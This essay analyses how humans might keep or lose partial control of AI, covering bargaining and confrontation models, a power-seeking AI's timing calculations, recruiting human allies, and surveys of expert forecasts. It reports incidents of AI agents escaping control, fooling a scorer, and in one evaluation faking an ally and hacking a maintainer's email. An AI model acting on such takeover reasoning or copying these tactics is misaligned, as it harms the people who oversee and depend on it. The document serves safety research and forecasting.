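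Salib and Goldstein limit their case to AI of moderate power and concede that legal rights won't restrain a system that can easily overpower humanity. They also compare peace with war, whereas Mohseni compares peace with life before AI. Contract rights could therefore prevent a war and still leave people worse off than they were before AI. Mohseni adds that courts could protect people who had lost their leverage only if whoever enforced the rulings cared about people or had binding rules built in.

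### Whether a stronger AI would bother

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, also supports legal rights for AI, but his optimism doesn't depend on people staying useful. In the discussion below his post, he argues that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier but less important. Hunter-gatherers almost never stand in anyone's way today, so few people have a reason to attack them. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

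This contradicts Mohseni's assumption that humans lose something when bargaining fails (δ > 0). Mohseni accepts that δ is zero, and humans keep their baseline, if the AI can get all it wants without affecting what people have. However, an AI with insatiable goals would want the land and energy that people use. The hunter-gatherer example rather supports Mohseni, since farmers and settlers took most of the land that hunter-gatherers had lived on, often without seeing them as a serious threat.

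Barnett anticipates a similar objection about wild animals, which people kill incidentally when they clear forests, and replies that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance themselves to keep up with AI systems. AI systems might also protect weaker agents because newer systems will one day overtake them. This last reason works only if today's systems expect their successors to protect weaker agents too.

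A commenter objected that a bargain between a strong party and a weak one can amount to extortion, and that the terms would get worse as people had less to offer. Barnett answered that even extortion would probably leave people better off than if AI had never existed, because the economy would grow so much, and that they could still expect a comfortable retirement. He acknowledged that he had not fully defended this. In Mohseni's model, growth makes people cheap to support, but an AI that neither needs nor fears them gains nothing by supporting them, so a full defence would have to show why it would do so.

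### When an AI would rather fight

Mohseni also assumes that the two sides will settle if a deal is better for both than a breakdown. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) excludes a settlement. The AI in its model either submits to human control or tries to seize power, and the attempt always succeeds.

The AI earns a reward *r* at each step while it runs. If it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability ε at each step. If it confronts them, it pays a one-time cost *C* and then runs forever. With a discount factor β, which measures how much it values the next step compared with the present one, its gain from confrontation is

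Δ = β*r*/(1 − β) − *C* − *r*/(1 − β(1 − ε))

With a discount factor β of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, confrontation is worth 99*r* minus its cost, and cooperation is worth about 50*r*. The AI does better by confronting humans if that costs less than about 49 steps of reward. A less patient AI, with a β of 0.9, would cooperate even if confrontation had no cost. In Saklakov's model, an aligned AI counts harm to people as an enormous cost, so it never attacks.

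The assumption that confrontation is certain to succeed matters a great deal. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the patient AI would need at least a 51% chance of success for confrontation to be worthwhile, even if it had no other downside. Few systems would have that chance early on, when bargaining is most likely to be useful.

Saklakov also argues that if the AI loses nothing by confronting humans, they will expect an attack and try to shut it down first, so there is no stable peace. A lower risk of shutdown would make cooperation more attractive to the AI. Reducing that risk from 1% to 0.1% per step cuts the patient AI's gain from confrontation from about 49*r* to 8*r*, before subtracting losses from fighting. Removing the risk altogether makes the gain negative. But to secure peace this way, humans would have to give up one of their main means of control, and the AI would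 have to believe that they wouldn't take it back.

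## Whether partial control lasts

A bargain between humans and AI systems, or between two rival states, reflects how strong each side is when they make it. If one side's strength then grows faster, the bargain may not hold for long.

Suppose that two sides both grow exponentially, and that side A's growth rate exceeds side B's by *d* a year. After *t* years, A's resources have grown by a factor of e^(*dt*) relative to B's. When A holds 10% of the total, B has nine times as much, so A draws level when e^(*dt*) = 9, which gives

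*t* = ln 9 / *d*

| Difference in growth rates *d*, per year | Time from 10% to 50% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 110 years | 220 years |
| 0.2 | 11 years | 22 years |
| 1.0 | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |

A division of control lasts only if the difference stays close to zero or keeps changing sign. With a difference of 1.0, a minor power would become an equal one within a single parliamentary term, while with a difference of 0.02, several generations of politicians would have time to respond.

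### How long a leader stays ahead

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a single project could come to dominate even if AI develops gradually and in many places. Many people expect AI to develop this way and conclude that nobody will dominate, because rivals will always be close behind. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, but still put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

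As evidence, he pointed out that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He also thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

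The faster economies grow, the shorter the lead one needs to be a given number of times larger than another. If two otherwise identical economies grow at rate *g* and one is *L* years ahead, the leader is e^(*gL*) times as large. At 3% growth, a 30-year lead makes it about 2.5 times as large, and at 30% growth a three-year lead does the same. That advantage would not be enough to conquer the world, so Kokotajlo's argument also depends on new weapons being far better than old ones.

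The leader could use whatever others published and keep its own discoveries secret, so it would always have the largest stock of ideas, even if it invented less than everyone else combined.

Kokotajlo later decided that this argument was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival acquires 100 ideas a year, so the leader is one year ahead. If public research then makes everyone's progress ten times as fast, the rival needs about five weeks to acquire 100 ideas. The leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

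Secrecy therefore preserves a lead only if the leader makes much of the progress itself. Kokotajlo still thought a company with 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also pointed out that the company might gain control of its government through lobbying and activism, without having to defeat it in a war.

Countries have more ways than companies to turn a lead into lasting growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay, starts from the possibility that AI makes growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, because AI workers produce output that pays for more AI workers. In the essay's model, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ reaches *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*) after *t* years, where *k* is a constant, so larger economies grow faster. Take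 two countries that start with 60% and 40% of output and neither trade nor share technology. When the larger one has doubled in size, its share is 67%. When it has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%, and the smaller country has grown slightly less than threefold.

Trade among the other countries makes it harder for the leader to outgrow them. The United States has about 25% of world output. If the other countries traded with one another, it could not outgrow them until its share exceeded half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

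Copying may be a bigger obstacle, since other countries can buy a robot and take it apart. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would reduce its own companies' sales. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks and spying to fall sharply once AI systems do the research, because no humans would then know the secrets.

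A large share of the world economy might not be enough for dominance. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an interview about AI and nuclear deterrence, reports that even a first strike that was 95% effective would not change the stakes. Against 300 warheads, such a strike would miss 15. The attacker also couldn't rehearse on the real target, so it wouldn't know beforehand whether the strike would be 95% or 60% effective.

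### Whether the stronger side can copy the weaker

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption gives a reason to expect differences in growth to disappear. Suppose that people, helped by AI systems that work for them, hold 99% of the world's resources, and a misaligned AI holds 1%. If the AI invests in robot factories to gain influence, people can do the same at 99 times the scale. Both sides then grow at the same rate, and the AI keeps its 1% share.

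The name comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy too, so no such strategy can exist.

If the assumption holds, people who start with most of the resources could keep them indefinitely. EleutherAI relies partly on the same idea, and its forecast that uncooperative labour levels off at about 25% would fail without something like it. But Christiano himself listed many ways the assumption could break down, and critics have pressed several of them:

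- People may not be able to build AI that serves them equally well, since training favours easily measured goals, as in Christiano's "whimper" story.
- Some strategies suit only a small player. A rogue AI can hide, but humanity can't hide from it, and people can't strike first at a rival they don't know about.
- People need food, clean air and a tolerable climate, so an AI that needs none of these can threaten them in ways they can't return.
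- An AI might talk people into wanting something else, while its own goals stay fixed.
- The 99% belongs to many states, companies and individuals who disagree with each other. Simple goals are easier to unite around.
- Conflict can destroy what both sides want, which favours whichever side minds less.

The last problem arises even when both sides could carry out the same plan. Suppose people hold 90% of everything and an AI holds 10%. Either side can try to take everything, with a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of ruining the world. Trying would raise the AI's expected share from 10% to 60% but lower people's from 90% to 60%. People would therefore be foolish to copy the AI's strategy and would have to prevent the AI's attempt instead.

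### Act now, wait or settle for less

Classic arguments about AI takeover usually assume that the AI could take over easily, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what it would do if it could not take over easily. He compares the AI's best "rogue" option, in which it seeks power that people did not intend it to have, with its best non-rogue option. The AI's choice depends on how much it wants the power, what it would have to do to get it, how likely it is to fail, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be if it didn't try.

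An employee who considers hacking her company's payment system faces a similar choice. She may want the money but hold back because she dislikes deceiving her colleagues, fears prison, or already has a good job. If she could take the money in a hundred ways with no chance of getting caught, most of these reasons would stop mattering. She could pick a method that didn't trouble her conscience, and even a slight wish for more money would be enough to motivate her. Unlike a weaker AI, a superintelligent one with many easy routes to power would be in that position.

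A weaker AI must also decide when to try to take full control. Suppose it values full control at 100 and either failure or replacement at 0. An attempt has a 20% chance of success today and would have a 50% chance next year, but there is a 40% chance that the AI's developer will replace it first. Acting now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 30, so the AI should accept any peaceful arrangement worth more than 30. If the chance of replacement rises to 70%, waiting is worth only 15. The AI would then accept any arrangement worth more than 20, but without such an offer it would act at once. Replacing models quickly therefore makes the AI willing to accept less, but it also makes early attempts more likely. Four out of five of those attempts would fail, and people might learn from them.

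The example assumes that the AI sees some value in a peaceful arrangement. In a discussion of Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, one commenter guesses that this value would be very close to zero, because a misaligned AI's goals would hardly overlap with human ones. If so, the AI would have little reason to accept such an arrangement.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, suggests offering AIs resources that help with almost any goal, such as computing power. He is more optimistic about AIs whose goals are short-term or easy to satisfy than about those that always want more. Such offers make little difference to an AI that can already take whatever it wants, so settling for less is most plausible in a middle period. The commitment problem makes it hard to extend a deal beyond that period.

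Carlsmith thinks people might avoid a single dominant AI, but mainly because other powerful AI systems would hold it back. People would then depend on those systems, which could unite against humans or separately stop following instructions.

*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a world in which AI systems run factories and investment firms, write most code, and detect most of the bad behaviour by other AI systems. Christiano expects such a world even if things go well. The danger, as in his "bang" story, is that many systems could fail together. People could not foresee this from the growth formula, because they could still own everything on the day before the systems stopped obeying.

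### Human allies

Christiano returned to the subject in the 2026 Hinton Lectures, held in Toronto on 9–11 November, with one evening each on alignment, oversight and coordination (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

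An AI could begin working against a company or government without being stronger than all of humanity. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano said such an AI could recruit human allies or "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government tried to shut it down, the AI could also create confusion about what was happening. Ordinary people might not know whether AI had caused the problem or whether a government or technology company was abusing AI.

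A small player can gain a lot of bargaining power when larger players are in conflict. Suppose two human blocs hold 48% and 42% of military and economic power, and AI systems hold 10%. If the blocs unite, they outweigh the AI systems nine to one. If they are enemies, siding with the AI systems would bring the weaker bloc to 52% or the stronger one to 58%. Any two of the three outweigh the third, so the AI systems have as strong a bargaining position as either bloc without waiting 11 years to grow from 10% to 50%.

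Confusion would also be easy to create where people already distrust each other. If Claude really had been sabotaging the Pentagon, the order to remove it would have looked much the same to the public as the one in the dispute with Anthropic. After the July attack, OpenAI and Hugging Face took about a week to realise they were investigating the same incident, even though the agents had mainly been trying to fool an automated scorer.

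Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a smaller example from the lectures. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a software-sharing site. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. The first agent also hacked the maintainer's email.

The agent invented its ally, which is easier than recruiting a real one because real allies have their own interests and may change sides. Its target was also a software maintainer rather than a government with investigators. The case is good evidence that a model may manufacture social pressure to complete a task, but weak evidence that one could hold a political coalition together.

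Rivalry also makes it harder to stop developing AI. Christiano is particularly worried that the United States might decide that further development is unsafe only after an adversary has obtained the technology. He said in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that AI companies' security was too weak to prevent this. If a company delayed a dangerous system, someone else might steal it or learn how to build it. Such theft would keep control divided among humans, but no one could then slow down alone, even if their own AI was becoming harder to control.

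### How rivals could expose an AI

An AI that looks for allies among rival factions risks being reported each time it approaches one. If each faction it approaches has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 49% with three factions and 89% with ten. The AI needs a faction that wants its help more than it wants to embarrass a rival, and the other factions must not find out.

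Rivals also have reasons to look for evidence that a company would prefer not to find. Hugging Face noticed the July intruders before OpenAI did, and California's lawsuit alleges dozens of escapes that OpenAI had not made public. A company with no competitors, regulators or outside researchers might have kept such incidents secret or never discovered them.

A false accusation could also help a rival, so if China accused an American model of secretly seeking power, American officials might suspect an attempt to slow them down. An AI could encourage that suspicion. Rivalry is therefore more useful when an outsider whom both sides trust can check the evidence, for example by examining preserved logs or testing a copy of the model. Public resistance could likewise force a government to act, but an AI could also turn that resistance against a government trying to shut the AI down.

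Whether rivalry helps people or the AI depends partly on timing. A faction that gains a decisive advantage from the AI's help within weeks has little reason to fear being found out a year later. If the benefits arrive slowly, other factions have time to discover that it is working with the AI and respond.

### Signs of a transition

No single measurement can tell a stable division from the early part of a takeover, but several would change in different ways.

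| What to observe | In a stable division | In a transition |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of computing power, research and output | Move slowly and in both directions | One party gains year after year, at a rising rate |
| Time rivals need to match the leader | Shrinks as progress speeds up | Stays the same or grows as progress speeds up |
| Access to technology | Rivals can still buy, copy or develop it | The leader withholds it and stops publishing |
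| Disputes | Weaker parties sometimes win, and stronger ones comply | One party ignores decisions against it |
| Shutdown drills | People switch systems off and keep essential services going | Operators cancel drills because they can't cope without the systems |
| Monitoring | People and independently built systems find each other's mistakes | One family of models does most of the work and most of the checking |

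A lag between competitors is hard to interpret without knowing how fast AI is improving. If a model's useful output doubles every year, a rival three months behind has about 84% of the leader's output. If it doubles every three months, the same rival has half. Observers should therefore track the lag multiplied by the growth rate, which is the exponent in the earlier formula.

Secrecy is also an ambiguous sign that one company is pulling ahead. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" before that happened, and some AI companies already have much stronger models than the ones they sell. But a company might withhold a model because it is dangerous. Outsiders could learn more by asking whether the company uses the model to build its successor, and whether anyone else can inspect it.

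A fall in incidents may be the most misleading sign. Christiano argued in 2023 that an AI whose minor misbehaviour keeps getting caught might learn either to behave well or to avoid anything that people would detect. He therefore thought it fairly likely that people would not see offences grow steadily from small to large. Repeating audits on archived models, as EleutherAI recommends, could help show which of the two a model has learned.

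## How likely forecasters think these outcomes are

Researchers have asked officials, AI experts and professional forecasters how likely people are to lose control of AI. Most of their questions are about extinction, mass death or a complete loss of control, so the answers are only indirect evidence about partial control.

### What American officials expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Americans who work on defence, intelligence, diplomacy and technology policy. Of the 350 people invited, 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and half of those had at least ten years' service.

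Respondents estimated the probability that AI "operates outside human control within ten years". The median answer was 33%, and 87% said 10% or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends, so the median describes few people's views well.

Respondents were much less worried about mass death. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050. If everyone answered both questions, at least 61% gave a 10% or greater chance to AI escaping human control but a less than 10% chance to such a catastrophe. Many therefore seem to think AI could escape control without killing people on that scale. They may have been imagining a brief lapse, a slow loss of influence or a bloodless takeover, but the results don't show which.

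The right answer depends heavily on how the question defines AI operating outside human control. If the definition includes the attack on Hugging Face, which began four days before the survey closed, the answer was already 100%. Respondents who said 15% presumably had something longer or more serious in mind.

The survey also asked about gradual loss of control, but not how likely it is. When respondents ranked the threats AI poses to national security, 39% put "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" in their top three, compared with 72% for misuse by adversaries. Respondents might have ranked a threat highly because they thought it was likely or because they thought it would be severe.

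Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and do not claim the sample is representative. People who worry about AI were probably more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about it.

### Dividing existential risk among scenarios

An older survey distinguished more carefully between the ways AI could cause a disaster. In August 2020, researchers wrote to 135 specialists in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies, which they summarised in 2021. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause.

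Two of the scenarios were Christiano's. In his "bang" story, as the survey described it, people die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. In his "whimper" story, they permanently lose *some* influence, leaving them with a form of partial control. The other choices were a single hostile AI that quickly dominates the world, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios".

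The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". Respondents therefore rated slow decline about as likely as sudden takeover, which had received far more attention. But they disagreed widely, and for every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

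These figures are conditional on AI causing an existential catastrophe. If a respondent thought there was a 10% chance of such a catastrophe and gave the "whimper" scenario 12% of that, the scenario's overall probability would be 1.2%. The survey also left out losses of influence too mild or temporary to count as existential, and therefore most situations in which people keep substantial control.

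Individual forecasters sometimes give much higher figures for a gradual route. Kulveit and colleagues quote one who put the total probability at 50%, with 40 percentage points between 2030 and 2040. In this forecast, the process would most likely involve automating enough industries to sustain an economy without people. The last humans die in the 2040s, so gradual loss is again a stage on the way to extinction.

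### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Participants could read each other's reasons and change their answers between rounds. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Three of the risks resemble the forms of lost control described in earlier sections.

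| Source of catastrophic harm | With no new safeguards | With cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Power concentrated in the hands of those who own or use AI | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% |
| Races between companies or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts expected safeguards to help less against concentrated power than against races. One said that the organisations building AI are often the best placed to benefit from it, so technical fixes alone would not reverse the trend.

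These are probabilities of harm, not of losing control. An expert could be certain that AI will concentrate power by 2030 and still give a low probability because they expect the worst effects to come later. A faulty AI system that caused $100 billion in losses would count as catastrophic even if engineers regained control of it within a day.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was a clear case of a state using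 its means of control, but it didn't count as restricting a first release because Anthropic had already released both models.

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the panel also saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. This could happen through AI-enabled coups or through leaders gradually extending their powers, but a country can also become authoritarian without AI playing any part.

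Other surveys combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In February 2026, 59 people who lead or influence work on existential risk answered a similar question.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
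|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 59 leading figures in existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| The institute's AI experts, 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 111 national security practitioners, 2026 | AI operating outside human control | Ten years | 33% |

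The event with the shortest deadline has the highest median estimate. This could be partly because the respondents differ between rows, but the most likely explanation is that "outside human control" covers many outcomes that the other questions exclude.

### Overlap, sequence and definition

Adding up estimates for different risks can count the same future more than once. For example, a race between companies might produce a misaligned AI system, and a small group might then use the emergency to seize power. Someone who accepted all three figures that Saeri and colleagues report for a world with no new safeguards would put the chance of at least one of these catastrophes at 18% if they overlapped as much as possible, about 43% if they were independent, and about 52% if no two could happen together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes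 are probably correlated.

Timing causes a similar problem when one outcome leads to another. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI systems and people will come to share power within ten years, and a two-thirds chance that any such arrangement will end in an AI takeover before the ten years are up. The forecaster should say 30% if asked whether power will be shared at any point in that period, but 10% if asked whether it will be shared at the end.

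Forecasters also disagree about what counts as losing control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes cases in which people passively cede control, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mostly sets these aside. One of the 59 leading figures did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

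*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. These estimates cover only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so they exclude outcomes in which people live comfortably under permanent AI rule.

### One person's views, three answers

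Suppose a forecaster sorts every possible future of the next ten years by the most serious thing that happens in it. The last three columns show which futures count as a loss of control under three definitions.

| Most serious outcome | Probability | Permanent AI takeover | Costly or impossible to reverse | AI outside human control at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions keep control | 55% | No | No | No |
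| A small group seizes power with obedient AI | 5% | No | No | No |
| Agents escape for a month, then people stop them | 14% | No | No | Yes |
| AI systems keep a share of power that people can't take back | 7% | No | Yes | Yes |
| People gradually lose most influence and could regain it only at great cost | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems take over permanently | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total counted as loss of control** | | **10%** | **26%** | **40%** |

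The forecaster could truthfully answer 10%, 26% or 40%. If half of a panel used the narrowest definition and half used the broadest, people with identical beliefs would appear to disagree. Differences in definition may explain some of the spread in the officials' answers. All three definitions leave out the small group's coup because its AI obeys people, even though most citizens would have lost control of their government.

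### What the estimates rest on

Forecasts of short lapses in control have the best evidence, since agents escaped their developer's control several times in 2026. Another lapse of a few days seems very likely within ten years. These incidents provide much less evidence about lasting losses of control.

Formal models don't fill this gap, because someone would have to judge how well each model fits the world before turning EleutherAI's projections or Mohseni's percentages into a forecast.

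Forecasters could make their reasoning easier to check by separately estimating the probability of each step toward a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) found no expert estimates of the steps in its own model of an AI catastrophe. Without such estimates, two people can give the same overall probability for different reasons. One might think that companies will probably never build a dangerous system, and the other that they will build one but keep it under control.

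Expertise is also hard to judge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. This may be because learning the arguments persuades people, or because worried people are more likely to learn them. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10–20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

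### A question about partial control

None of these surveys asks directly how likely partial control is. An earlier set of forecasting questions did include "administrative disempowerment" by AI before 2030, but its designers wanted to know whether this would be a warning sign of catastrophe. A more direct question could read:

*Imagine the world on 31 December 2036. Read down this list and stop at the first statement that is true. Divide 100 points among the statements according to how likely you are to stop at each.*

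1. *AI systems can overrule every government, and people have no realistic way to regain control.*
2. *A small group controls the most capable AI systems, and no court, election or rival can remove it.*
3. *AI systems hold resources or legal powers that no government could take back without a war.*
4. *Governments could not switch off the AI systems that run essential services without leaving a tenth of some major country's people short of food, power or medical care for a month.*
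5. *A group of AI agents has been running for at least 90 days despite attempts to stop it.*
6. *None of the above.*

The outcomes can't overlap because respondents stop at the first true statement, and the fixed date removes the confusion about timing. A follow-up could ask how likely the situation in each of statements 2 to 5 is to change to the one in statement 1 within another ten years. That would distinguish forecasters who expect partial control to last from those who see it as the start of a takeover. Some answers would still depend on judgement, especially about what people could realistically take back, but a government could test the statement about essential services well before 2036 by running a shutdown drill.
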